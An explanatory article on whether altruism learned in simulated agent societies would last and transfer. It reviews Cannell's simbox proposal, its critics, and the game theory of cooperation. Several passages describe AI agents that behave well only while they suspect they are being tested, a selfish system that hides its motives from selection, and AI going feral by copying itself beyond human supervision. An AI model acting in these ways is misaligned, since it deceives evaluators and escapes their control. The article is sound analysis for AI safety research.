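# What simulated agent societies can and cannot show about learned altruism

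## Altruism, cooperation and the proposal to train them in simulated societies

A simulated agent society is a computer program in which many software agents interact and affect one another's success. Researchers have built such societies since the 1980s, mostly to study how helping can arise among individuals who would each do better by not helping. The early agents followed rules of a line or two, such as "help whoever helped you last time". Later ones were neural networks that learned by trial and error, and the newest are language models that talk to one another. Many of these programs are agent-based models, which simulate each agent and each interaction instead of solving equations for population averages.

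Biologists and social scientists wanted to explain cooperation in animals and people. Some people who worry about AI safety want to go further and raise AI systems in simulated societies until the systems are altruistic, check the result, and then release those systems, or new ones built to the same design, into the real world. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Jacob Cannell, 2022) sets out a detailed version of this plan. Judging the plan requires care with the word "altruism", because people use it for at least two different things.

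### Behaviour, motive and payoff

Altruism in the behavioural sense is acting in a way that benefits another and leaves oneself worse off, whatever the motive. A bee that dies stinging an intruder qualifies, and so does a program that gives away a point every turn. An altruistic motive is caring about another's good for its own sake. Someone who wants to help but never gets the chance has the motive without the behaviour. Below, "altruism" on its own means the behaviour.

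A small game makes the costs exact. Two players choose once, neither seeing the other's choice, whether to help. Helping costs the helper c = 1 and gives the other player b = 3. The first player's payoffs are these:

| | Second player helps | Second player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First player helps | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| First player refuses | 3 | 0 |

In the donation game, the simplest form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to help the other. Refusing earns a player 1 more than helping, whatever the other player does, but both get 2 if they both help and nothing if they both refuse. The game is therefore a social dilemma, a situation in which each player does better by not helping, but all do better if all help than if none do. Cooperating means choosing the helping action in such a dilemma. A defector takes the benefits of others' cooperation without cooperating.

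Cooperation can also benefit the cooperator. Suppose the same two players meet ten times, and the second player helps in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the first player did last. A first player who always refuses gets 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while one who always helps gets 20 in total. The best plan is to help nine times and refuse on the tenth, for a total of 21, so a selfish player who can work this out will cooperate for nine rounds. An observer could not tell this player from one who cares about the partner until the tenth round. Even then, an agent that helps to the end may not care about its partner, because it may not know that the end has come, or it may follow a fixed rule and have no motives at all.

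Each act of help in those ten rounds immediately lowers the player's payoff by 1, but the player's conduct over all ten rounds brings a net gain. Anyone who reports altruism in a simulation therefore has to state the period over which they measured the helper's losses and gains.

The public goods game is used for larger groups. Each player starts with some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. Suppose four players have 10 coins each and the pot doubles. If all give everything, each ends with 20. A lone holdout among three givers ends with 25, and a lone giver among three holdouts ends with 5. The dilemma is that each coin given returns only half a coin to its giver, even though it produces two for the group. With twenty players and the same doubling, the giver gets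 back only a tenth of a coin, so giving costs the giver more in a larger group even though the total benefit of each coin stays the same.

### Selection and learning

Simulated agents can come to help others in two ways. One is selection, in which the program has a population of strategies play a game, then fills the next generation with copies of those that scored well, with occasional random changes (mutations). Individual agents do not improve. For example, suppose a hundred agents, half of them helpers and half defectors, meet at random in the donation game. Everyone receives help about half the time, which is worth 1.5 on average. Helpers lose 1 by helping and end up with 0.5, while defectors keep the full 1.5. Defectors therefore leave more copies, and the average payoff falls towards zero as helpers become rarer. Altruism survives selection only under special conditions, which mathematical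 theory can state fairly exactly.

Learning changes a single agent during its own life. The usual method is reinforcement learning: the agent tries an action, the program returns a number called the reward, and an update rule makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. Two learners who play single rounds for the payoffs above will tend to learn to refuse. But the designer chooses the reward, and can add the partner's gain, multiplied by a weight w, to the agent's own reward. Helping then changes the agent's reward by 3w − 1, which is positive once w exceeds one third, so a competent learner will help. This shows that the learner can find the behaviour the designer rewards, but it is little evidence of whether altruism would arise or last without that added reward.

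Training an AI system resembles learning, in that an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside one network step by step towards higher reward or better prediction. The wider development process is more like selection, because developers train many versions, drop the ones that score badly, and copy what works in rival laboratories. Cannell similarly describes progress in AI as an evolutionary research process guided by shared benchmarks. The likeness is loose, since developers change their designs on purpose and mutation is undirected. But learning and selection both act on what agents do. If a caring agent and a calculating one behave alike in every training situation, they earn the same score, so the score does not favour the caring one.

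### Cannell's proposal

Cannell runs a startup and blogs about brains and AI. In the title, "LOVE" stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", and a simbox is a simulation sandbox, a sealed virtual world. The subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can learn whatever people can learn. Cannell argues that engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation, and that AGI is probably more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so it would be reckless to test it first in the real world.

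The agents would grow up somewhat as children do. At first, a selfish drive that Cannell calls empowerment would lead them to seek control over the future and keep many options open, and so to explore and learn skills. Because they live among other agents, they would also have to learn to predict what the others want. The designers would then have to connect this learned model to each agent's own goals, so that the agent comes to work for what others value, or for their empowerment where their values are too hard to model.

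Making that connection is difficult because nobody knows in advance where in the network the model of others will form. Cannell borrows a solution from a conjecture about the brain. Babies seem to be born with a crude face detector, little better than a detector of smiley faces. It fires at the same moments as the much better face circuits that develop later, and the older parts of the brain use this correlation to identify which new circuit to connect to. Designers could similarly build in a crude detector of other agents' welfare, or find the right circuit in one trained agent and reuse it as the detector in the next. Cannell concedes that timing is also a problem, since an agent that becomes altruistic too early may never learn enough about others, while one that does so too late may already be powerful and selfish.

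The first world could be a text adventure run by a language model, followed by something like the building game Minecraft and eventually by rich fantasy worlds in which magic takes the place of technology. Designers would steer agents into situations where their interests diverge from those of other agents. Panels of human observers would score the agents' choices, and narrow AI programs trained to predict those scores would rate far more cases than people could watch. Cannell expects an agent's scores to fluctuate while it is young and would not count early selfishness against it.

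The judges could also search an agent's memories and read its inner monologue, which might reduce the need to infer motive from behaviour, though it is unclear how much. In *the shard theory alignment scheme*, a LessWrong discussion that predates the essay, johnswentworth objected that even in people the monologue captures only a small part of what the mind is doing. Cannell replied that a summary is useful because it leaves things out, and that developers could train other programs to examine any moment of thought in more detail.

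The last test takes place at the end of the simulated world, when one agent has beaten the rest and acquired overwhelming magical powers. It can sacrifice its own life to revive all the others and give them lasting power, or it can keep permanent power for itself and leave them dead. Cannell chose this as a stand-in for the choice a real AGI might one day face about humanity. It corresponds to a tenth round of the donation game, because nobody is left who could repay or punish the winner, so helping no longer makes sense as an investment. Cannell adds a second way of scoring, in which the losers judge. The simulators copy the other agents out of several finished worlds, show them what each winner made, and let them choose which world to be revived in.

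The proposal works only if the agents do not know that they are in a simulation. An agent that knew might try to talk its way out. And if it believed that someone was judging it and would reward it, it would have a selfish reason to behave well, so its good behaviour would reveal little about whether it is altruistic. Cannell worries that belief in an afterlife with a moral judgement would spoil the experiment just as surely, so the designers would have to write belief systems without such a judgement, or with one on matters unrelated to altruism. Early Greek philosophy and Confucianism give Cannell some hope that such cultures are possible.

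The agents would therefore live in low-technology worlds and have no concept of a computer. Cannell wants to keep human knowledge away from any untested system. That condition rules out current language models, because their training text is full of computers, simulations and discussions of AI safety tests.

Most agents would never leave the simulation. Developers would use the simulations to test designs, then train a successful design afresh outside. Cannell estimates that this adds about one training run, so a developer who would need N runs without simboxes would need N + 1 with them. The new agent would then meet people for the first time. The plan therefore depends on Cannell's claim that agents that have learned to recognise and serve many kinds of agent, with many kinds of values, should have learned something general enough to cover humans as well. As evidence, Cannell points to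 people, who sympathise with animals and even with imaginary creatures that evolution never prepared them for.

### First objections

In the LessWrong discussion, a participant asked whether the simbox would include actual humans and, if so, how they would be kept safe. Without them, the AGI would face in humans a kind of being it had never met. Cannell replied that humans might take part early on but were not required. The participant also doubted that "recognise agents and empower them" is as simple a principle as it sounds, because a simple animatronic robot gives people a strong impression of agency, and an AGI that empowered such robots would be doing the wrong thing. The example weakens the appeal to human sympathy, since people's readiness to feel for almost anything is as much evidence that concern can be misdirected as that it can spread widely.

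Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, made a related point in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022). Byrnes thinks simbox testing is an excellent idea as an extra layer of protection, but warns that the same training procedure might produce kind agents in the box and dangerous ones outside it, because the two worlds differ. They differ partly by design, since keeping agents ignorant of computers protects the test, but this also widens the gap between the tested agent and the released one.

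Byrnes thinks how much this matters depends on how well the developers understand their own method. With a theory of why it should produce altruism, they can design simulations to test the places where the theory might fail. If they have only tinkered until the scores were good, any difference between the simulated and real worlds could matter. Cannell answered that most progress in AI has come from tinkering, and that people born in the year 0 and people born in 2000 are about equally capable of caring for others, despite the technological change in between. This comparison is weaker than it looks because both groups have human brains, with the same social instincts, and the dispute is about whether an artificial design would be as robust.

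Another objection is that agents may cooperate without being altruistic. An agent trained where helping is rewarded may come to value others' welfare, but it may equally learn to help only as a way to get what it wants, and then it will stop when the rewards stop. Adding chances to cheat will expose some of these agents, but those clever enough to suspect a test have a reason to behave well until they leave the simulation. Cannell's answer is the sealed world, the final choice, and a rule that agents never receive the judges' scores, so they cannot learn to please the judges.

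The designers do see the scores, however, and they keep the designs that score well. This is selection at the level of designs, and it favours whatever earns good scores. Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, suggested in *Blog post review* (2022) that if the training reproduces human altruism, it will probably reproduce the human mixture of some real concern for others and a drive to look virtuous. These two motives lead to different behaviour mainly in cases that are hard to check.

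McCluskey also worried about how large the simulated society would need to be. A village is probably enough to expose many kinds of psychopathic agent, but showing how an agent treats outsiders takes a larger society, which may require too much computing power. A simulated world with few resources might also produce less ambitious agents than the same design would produce in the real world.

### Four tests

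The main question behind these objections is whether an agent that helps others in one simulation would still help in different circumstances. Researchers can study much of this without building an AGI. Four tests apply to every kind of evidence, from two-line strategies to language models. The tests measure behavior, so an agent could pass all of them without an altruistic motive.

The simplest test is whether helping persists over long runs. The researcher lets the simulation continue well after helping has become common, with mutation or learning still switched on, and repeats it from different random starts. The population passes if the rate of helping stays near its level in nearly all the runs. It fails if the rate collapses, or swings between high and low so that the result depends on when the run was stopped. Collapse can begin even when no selfish agents are present. Where everyone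 helps, selective helpers and indiscriminate ones earn the same, so chance alone can shift the mix between them. This neutral drift can leave a population that helps as much as before but can no longer resist selfish agents.

Resistance to exploiters depends on those defences. To test it, the researcher adds a few defectors, or better, agents trained to profit from this particular population, and watches for invasion, the spread of a strategy that was rare when it entered. A society passes if exploiters do worse than helpers and stay rare while the helpers go on helping one another. A society of 99 indiscriminate helpers fails at once, because a single defector earns 3 per meeting while the helpers earn just under 2. A society also fails if the helpers protect themselves by refusing everybody, because they are no longer altruistic even though the exploiters have not spread.

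To test whether helping is stable as numbers grow, the researcher enlarges the population or the group and keeps the other settings the same. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs and can all remember one another, while a thousand form 499,500. The agents pass if they help about as much in the large society as in the small one. They fail if their helping depends on everyone knowing everyone, or on a share of the common pot that shrinks with each new member, as in the public goods game.

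Cannell's plan relies most on testing whether learned altruism transfers to new partners or worlds. The researcher tests the agent with held-out partners, which it never met during training. They may come from a separate training run, follow unfamiliar strategies or be human. The researcher may also change the world's rules, its resources or whether helping still benefits the helper. An agent passes if it helps about as much in the new setting as it did in the old one, and clearly more than an agent without the training does. It fails if it helps only partners who share the habits of its training group, or if it repeats a sequence of moves that happened to benefit others in the training world but benefits nobody in the new one.

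## What mathematical theory says about when altruism can last

For agents that follow simple rules, mathematical theory can predict fairly exactly whether helping will persist, resist exploiters and survive as the population grows. It is less useful for predicting whether helping will carry over to other settings, because each result holds only for the game and population that the theorist specified.

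In the donation game, when players meet at random, helpers end up worse off than defectors by exactly what they give up to help. Altruism can last only if helpers receive help more often than defectors do, or if helping brings the helper some benefit in return. In *When is bigger better?*, the biologists Powers and Lehmann (2016) write the conditions for this in a common form, which makes it easy to see how each condition changes as groups grow.

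### Helping one's own kind

Assortment is the tendency of altruists to interact with other altruists more often than chance would bring about. Suppose a program matches each agent with one of its own type with probability r, and otherwise picks a partner at random from the whole population, in which a share p are helpers. A helper then meets another helper with probability r + (1 − r)p, while a defector meets a helper with probability (1 − r)p. If help is worth b to the recipient and costs the helper c, the average payoffs are:

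- for a helper, b[r + (1 − r)p] − c
- for a defector, b(1 − r)p

The difference between them is rb − c, so helpers leave more copies than defectors whenever rb > c. Biologists call r relatedness, and they call this condition Hamilton's rule, after William Hamilton, who published it in 1964. Researchers have since tested the rule on evolving robots.

With the earlier values of b = 3 and c = 1, r has to exceed one third. If half the population helps and r is 1/2, a helper meets another helper three times in four and averages 2.25 − 1 = 1.25. A defector meets a helper one time in four and averages 0.75. At r = 1/4, defectors do better, averaging 1.125 to the helpers' 0.875.

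The condition no longer contains p, the share of helpers, so the same inequality that lets a few helpers spread among defectors also lets a population of helpers keep out a few defectors. This is about as firm a guarantee as the theory offers, but it holds only while r stays high. In a simulation, the programmer's matching rule or the layout of the world sets r. If defectors find a way to mix with helpers, r falls and the guarantee no longer holds.

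In animals, relatedness usually comes from family. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings, so at these costs and benefits a gene for helping full siblings would spread but one for helping half-siblings would not. But the condition requires only statistical similarity, whatever its cause. Powers and Lehmann define relatedness as a covariance, which measures how strongly one agent's tendency to help predicts the same tendency in the agents it helps, compared with agents picked at random from the population.

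Identical copies of a program count as very close kin under this definition. If they interact only with one another, in a population that also contains other programs, r is 1 and any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper will spread. Two networks with the same architecture but different habits of helping are not kin in this sense. If every agent in the population is a copy of the same program, selection has no variation to act on, so there is no change for the rule to predict.

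When relatives live close together and compete for the same few places, helping one relative partly harms the others, so theorists use a lower value of r.

An agent that helps under Hamilton's rule need never recover the cost of helping, c. Its help is therefore altruistic in the behavioural sense over any period, even though helpers as a type do well. But this altruism transfers poorly to other environments. If a researcher moves unconditional helpers from a world with r = 1/2 to one with random partners, they will keep helping at first, but they will earn c less than any defectors there, and selection will remove them.

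### Repeated meetings

Help can also bring a return if the same two players meet again. This is direct reciprocity, helping those who have helped you. Let δ (delta) be the chance that another round follows the present one, so that the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, which means helping in the first round and then copying whatever the other player did last. Each act of help towards this partner costs c now and brings back b in the next round, if there is a next round. The expected return is δb, so helping pays when

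δb > c, or δ > c/b.

Comparing total payoffs over the whole game gives the same answer. Two tit-for-tat players help each other in every round, and each expects a total of (b − c)/(1 − δ). A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets b in the first round and nothing after that. The tit-for-tat player's total is larger exactly when δ exceeds c/b. If b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round must be more than one third. At δ = 0.9, which gives ten expected rounds, the tit-for-tat player expects 20 and the defector gets 3.

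This condition is Hamilton's rule with the chance of repayment in place of relatedness. But the helper recovers the cost over the whole game, so the condition explains cooperation between players who might be entirely selfish, not altruism measured over a lifetime.

The uncertain ending is essential because neither player has a selfish reason to help in a round they know is the last. That removes the reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Simple agents can be an exception. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that a program with too little memory to count the rounds may not be able to recognise the last one, so other outcomes are possible. Cooperation among limited agents could therefore disappear when more capable ones replace them, even if the game stays the same.

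In indirect reciprocity, reputation extends repayment to strangers, as an agent helps those who have helped somebody else. Powers and Lehmann report that a population of such agents keeps out constant defectors only if the probability that an agent correctly knows whether its partner helped last time exceeds c/b, which here is again one third. That probability depends on group size. In simulations they describe, where ten randomly chosen group members saw each interaction, helping was stable in groups of 20 and very rare in groups of 100.

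### The folk theorem

A high enough δ makes cooperation possible but not certain. In a population of constant defectors, a lone tit-for-tat player loses 1 to every partner and never gets it back, so defection sustains itself too. Such a situation is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by switching strategy alone. The folk theorem holds that, for large enough δ, every achievable pair of average payoffs can arise in some equilibrium if it gives both players at least what mutual defection would.

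In the proof, the two players can follow any pattern of play that leaves both better off than mutual defection, and each threatens to defect forever if the other departs from it. If both value future payoffs enough, neither will depart.

The pattern need not be fair. Suppose one player helps in every round and the other helps in every second round. The generous player averages (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 per round and the other averages (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. Both averages are above zero, and at δ = 0.9 the threat is strong enough to hold both players to the arrangement. Full cooperation, steady exploitation of one player by the other and permanent defection are all equilibria of the same game, so a test of persistence needs several random starts.

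A small share of reciprocators can spread among defectors if they arrive together. Suppose a share q of the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, with random partners and ten expected rounds. Tit-for-tat earns 20q − (1 − q) on average and defection earns 3q, so tit-for-tat does better once q exceeds 1/18, or about 6%.

### How cooperation drifts away

An equilibrium also has to withstand new strategies. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it outperforms every mutant strategy that enters in small numbers. It is neutrally stable if no rare mutant does better, though some may do equally well, so selection does not remove them. Theorists have known since the 1980s that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no evolutionarily stable strategy but infinitely many neutrally stable ones.

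*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) shows that neutral stability gives limited protection against invasion. When the chance of another round is large enough, a population can leave any equilibrium in two steps. Some neutral mutant can always spread by chance, and its presence gives an advantage to a second mutant that could not have invaded by itself. The paper calls this an indirect invasion.

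For example, in a population that plays only tit-for-tat, everyone helps in every round. With b = 3, c = 1 and ten expected rounds still, each agent earns 20. A mutant that always helps, whatever its partner does, also earns 20, so unconditional cooperators may spread by neutral drift until they make up a share x of the population.

Next, a constant defector appears. It gets 3 × 10 = 30 from an unconditional cooperator and 3 from a tit-for-tat player, which makes its average 30x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + 27x. The others earn 20 as long as defectors are rare. The defector does better when

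3 + 27x > 20, or x > 17/27,

which is about 63%. Passing that share lets defectors in but does not ensure that they take over. As they spread, they ruin the unconditional cooperators, who lose 10 to every defector they meet, much faster than they harm the tit-for-tat players, who lose 1. If only tit-for-tat and defection are left at the end, the 1/18 threshold decides between them. The invasion may therefore burn itself out when enough reciprocators remain, and it leads to lasting defection when drift has removed nearly all of them.

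Defection can also be invaded indirectly. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the neutral mutant is a suspicious form of tit-for-tat, which refuses in the first round and copies its partner afterwards. Among defectors it always refuses, just as they do, so it can drift into the population. A third strategy then appears, one that always helps in the first two rounds and copies its partner after that. Against a suspicious player it loses 1 in the first round, but both players help in every later round, for an expected total of 17. Against a constant defector it loses 1.9. With the payoffs used here, the third strategy spreads once suspicious players exceed about 10% of the population.

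Long simulations by García and van Veelen show populations cycling between cooperation and defection. Their result covers strategies of any complexity, so greater intelligence alone would not exempt agents from it. The result does not determine how long a population spends in each state, which García and van Veelen argue depends mostly on how new strategies arise.

Later work supports them on that point and gives a much more favourable picture of cooperation. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, found that more frequent mutation can increase cooperation, but they studied populations of at most 200. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, studied populations of up to 100,000. In the basic version of the 2026 model, each agent decides whether to cooperate using four probabilities,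 one for each possible outcome of the previous round. After playing, an agent usually compares itself with another chosen at random and may copy its strategy. With a small probability, it instead adopts a random new strategy.

Nowak found cooperation nearly all the time in populations of 1,000 under strong selection with mutation rates between 0.5% and 5%, even in donation games where the helper gives up almost as much as the recipient gains. At rates below 0.01%, the same populations defected more of the time. Cooperation usually broke down because reciprocators drifted into leniency, as in the tit-for-tat example. In a large population, a steady supply of mutants slows this drift by maintaining a mixture of strategies. It also shortens spells of defection by producing new reciprocators sooner.

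Cooperation in these runs still breaks down, though less often and for shorter periods, which is consistent with the proof that a population can leave any equilibrium. The result depends on how the program generates mutations. Nowak's mutations favour probabilities close to 0 or 1, on the grounds that most of the strategies that matter lie there, and cooperation was much less common without this bias. A researcher who wants to know whether helping persists would have to vary the mutation process as well as the length of the run.

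### What happens as groups grow

In the public goods game, the private return on a contribution is the multiplier divided by the number of players. If the pot triples, a player in a group of five gets back 3/5 = 0.6 of each coin contributed, and a player in a group of a hundred gets back 0.03.

Powers and Lehmann think the steady multiplier is unrealistic, since real benefits level off. Yeast cells break down sucrose into glucose that their neighbours can also use, but their growth rate rises only as the 0.15th power of the glucose concentration, so doubling the glucose raises growth by about 11%. When returns diminish like this, the private return shrinks faster than the simple division suggests. Other goods need a minimum number of contributors. Bark beetles, for example, can overcome a conifer's resin only by attacking in large numbers, and one more beetle makes a large difference near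 the threshold. With such goods, the helper gains most in groups of intermediate size.

Reciprocity has a different problem in groups, because a player who stops contributing to punish one free rider also punishes everyone else. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed this in 1988, using rules under which a player contributes if at least a certain number of others did last time. Powers and Lehmann explain that when groups form at random, the only stable rule of this kind is to contribute if all the others did. Under a more tolerant rule, the others can keep contributing despite a free rider, who then does better than they do.

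The strict rule is stable once common, but it spreads from rarity only if some groups happen to consist entirely of players who use it. The difficulty can be worked out for the numbers above. Suppose the pot triples, each game lasts ten expected rounds, and a share q of the population uses the strict rule while the rest never contribute. In a group of N, a strict player's companions all use the rule with probability q raised to the power N − 1. When they do, contributing earns 17 + 3/N more than defecting over the whole game. When they do not, the strict player contributes once, gives up 1 − 3/N, and stops. Setting the expected gain against the expected loss gives the share that the strict players need before they can increase:

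| Players in the group | Private return on one coin | Share of strict players needed to spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 97% |

Two-player tit-for-tat needed only 6%. Mistakes make cooperation even harder to sustain. If each of a hundred willing players fails to contribute 1% of the time, all of them contribute in only about 37% of rounds. Under the strict rule, the first failure starts the collapse.

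Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, sum up the 1988 work by saying that selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless relatedness is very high. In groups of a hundred or a thousand, they consider cooperation virtually impossible with reciprocity and kinship alone, so they turn to punishment and people's tendency to copy the majority.

This conclusion depends partly on the all-or-nothing rules. In *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, Takezawa and Price (2010) let players adjust their contributions continuously to the average of the others. In a talk, Takezawa called Boyd and Richerson's argument premature and said that this single change alters the results significantly. Gradual adjustment makes a group less fragile, since one lapse no longer ends cooperation, but it also weakens the response to a free rider.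 In a group of a hundred, a member who stops contributing lowers the average that the others see by about 1%, and players who match that average will hardly react within ten rounds.

People also cooperate less in larger groups, even when the incentives stay the same. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) had groups of different sizes play repeated dilemmas, with payoffs chosen so that the δ required for cooperation did not rise with the number of players. Cooperation still fell as groups grew, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what the other players will do.

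Some of these limits would be looser for software. Powers and Lehmann cite an experiment in which people had to remember whether each of 15 group members had cooperated the last time, and got it wrong 24% of the time. A program can keep a perfect record of a million partners, but the record is of little use if the program can respond only by withholding its contribution to a common pot. Relatedness also normally falls as a group grows, because more parents contribute to it. Workers in an insect colony, for example, are less related when more queens founded it. Copying a program a million times does not dilute relatedness, so Hamilton's rule could support altruism on a very large scale among identical agents. That altruism would benefit other copies, and the rule gives no reason to expect it to extend to humans.

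### Would the same conditions protect humans?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied these conditions to AI in 2023. He started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three requirements for natural selection: individuals vary, some leave more successors than others, and successors resemble their predecessors. AI development meets all three because developers drop some designs and copy others, as described earlier. Hendrycks argues that selection usually produces selfishness, and that the special conditions that produce altruism among humans would not make AI systems altruistic toward humans once those systems are far more capable than people.

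Copies of an AI system have high relatedness to one another but almost none to humans. Repayment works only while humans have something worth giving in return, and what they can offer loses value as AI systems overtake them. Competition between groups does not help either if a group made up only of AI systems does better than one that also has to support people. Hendrycks concludes that kinship and group loyalty might even set AI systems against humans.

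The conditions support much of this. They show that if helping humans puts the helper at a disadvantage and brings nothing in return, neither kinship nor reciprocity would stop selection from removing it. But selection works on general tendencies, and a tendency can spread because it benefits those who have it on average, even if many of the acts it produces do not. People adopt unrelated children and rescue animals that will never return the favor. Cannell's hope for a concern that extends beyond the training world relies on the same fact.

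An agent that helps everyone can come out ahead even if most of its partners can give nothing back. Suppose that helping lowers its payoff by 1, that some partners will return 3 with probability 0.9, and that the rest can return nothing. The agent still gains on average if more than 37% of its partners are able to reciprocate. This lasts only while it can't tell the two kinds of partner apart, or would lose more by doing so than it would save. A highly capable system would probably find it easy to tell them apart. If selection continues, it will then favour agents that help only those who can reciprocate. A concern for humans formed in training is more likely to last if selection stops afterwards, but selection continues as developers replace old systems with new ones.

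In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich dispute the claim that selection on AI will favour selfishness. They point out that Lewontin's requirements apply equally to animal breeding. They argue that Hendrycks uses these broad requirements to show that AI systems undergo natural selection, then draws conclusions that follow only for blind selection, where no one chooses the winners. Dog breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing. AI systems have so far been domesticated in the biological sense, because humans control their reproduction. GPT-5, for example, did not come from GPT-4 copying itself and competing in the wild.

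Breeding adds a penalty for refusing to help. If a breeder notices a refusal with probability d, and a noticed refusal reduces the agent's future copies by K, then selection favors helping humans whenever dK > c, even without relatedness or reciprocity. Both d and K depend on the breeder. Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication does not guarantee safety, since people have bred fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI. Competition between companies could also produce results that none of them intended, although Boudry and Friederich do not think a harsh market amounts to blind selection.

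The weak point is d. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Selecting for helpful conduct, like selecting for training scores, does not favour a caring system over a calculating one. Boudry and Friederich consider a selfish system that understands how humans are selecting it and hides its motives. They reply that this assumes the selfishness the argument was supposed to explain, and that for natural selection to be responsible, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This answers Hendrycks's claim about where selfishness would come from but, as they acknowledge, does not make deception less dangerous if selfishness arises in some other way.

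Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one situation. If AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money, no breeder would penalize selfishness, and blind selection could produce the selfish systems that Hendrycks fears. Boudry and Friederich add that sufficiently intelligent systems might instead plan their own evolution, in which case they, rather than humans, would choose the selection criteria.

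## Computer tournaments and evolving strategies in repeated games

The folk theorem alone does not determine which of the many equilibria of a repeated game a population will reach. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod began to study this experimentally with a tournament between computer programs.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod asked 14 researchers who had studied the Prisoner's Dilemma to submit a program that would play it. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points a round and mutual defection 1. If only one cooperated, the defector got 5 and the cooperator nothing. Two programs that always cooperated with each other scored 600 each, and two that always defected scored 200 each. The winner was the program with the most points over all its matches, whether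 or not it outscored any opponent.

Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points a match, against 500 for the runner-up. Axelrod then held a second tournament with 63 programs. The entrants had read an analysis of the first tournament and did not know how long the matches would be. Tit-for-tat won again.

Based on these results, Axelrod advised players not to try to outscore the other player, not to defect first, to answer both cooperation and defection in kind, and not to be too clever. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. Its high total came from long stretches of mutual cooperation, in which helping earned it more than refusing would have. The result is therefore about cooperation that benefits the cooperator, and has little bearing on altruism.

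Some of the 63 programs made random choices, so the winner could vary from run to run. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. A related but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which Axelrod had ranked third, won 31%.

### How the winner depends on the field

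The tournament format also helped tit-for-tat. The top eight programs in the first tournament never defected first, and their order depended largely on how well they scored against two of the lower-ranked programs. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) used the original scores to test a different format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these contests, while the original runner-up won 30%. When only the top eight played one another, tit-for-tat tied for last place.

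Axelrod had also let the 63 programs reproduce in proportion to their scores, without mutation, and tit-for-tat ended up as the most common survivor. In a review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the game theorist Ken Binmore points out that tit-for-tat made up little more than a sixth of the population, and that it came first from only about a quarter of all possible starting mixtures. Axelrod had also simulated matches of fixed length by mistake, which would have given an advantage to a program that defected in the last round, but nobody had submitted one.

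Binmore's main example includes all 26 programs with at most two internal states, rather than a hand-picked selection. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. From a wide variety of starting mixtures, more than half of the final population played GRIM, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever. GRIM does better than tit-for-tat against, for example, a program that alternates between defecting and cooperating whatever its opponent does. Tit-for-tat always responds one move late, so it scores 0 and 5 in turn, an average of 2.5. GRIM soon defects every time and averages 3.

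Forgiveness matters more when players make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, just as the first goes back to cooperating, and they keep taking turns defecting until another accident. Over a long game with occasional errors, all four combinations of moves become equally common. In the donation game used earlier, with b = 3 and c = 1, the average payoff falls from 2 to 1, however rare the errors are.

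Two players using win-stay, lose-shift return to helping each other two rounds after an accidental refusal. Each repeats its last move if the other player helped and switches if the other refused. In the round after the accident, the player who refused does so again because its partner helped, and the partner switches to refusing. Both have now been refused, so both switch back to helping. The rule also blocks one way that cooperation can be lost through drift. After accidentally refusing a partner who always helps, a win-stay, lose-shift player keeps refusing, so unconditional helpers earn less and cannot spread by drift. The rule therefore protects cooperation by exploiting the most altruistic members of the population. It is weak against constant defectors because it helps them every second round. A defector averages 1.5 per round this way, less than the 2 that win-stay, lose-shift players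 get from one another, but it would come out ahead if the benefit of help were less than twice what the helper gives up.

In Knight and colleagues' re-run of the second tournament, flipping 1% of moves reduced cooperation from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program, which had a routine for escaping alternating defections, finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat.

In the largest study of this kind, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 45,600 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies, with and without noise, and with fixed and uncertain match lengths. No strategy did well in all conditions. One designed for noisy play won at least half of the modest-noise tournaments it entered, but twelve others had better typical ranks in fixed-length tournaments without noise. Two of the top 15 strategies in those fixed-length tournaments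 were given the number of rounds and defected in the last two.

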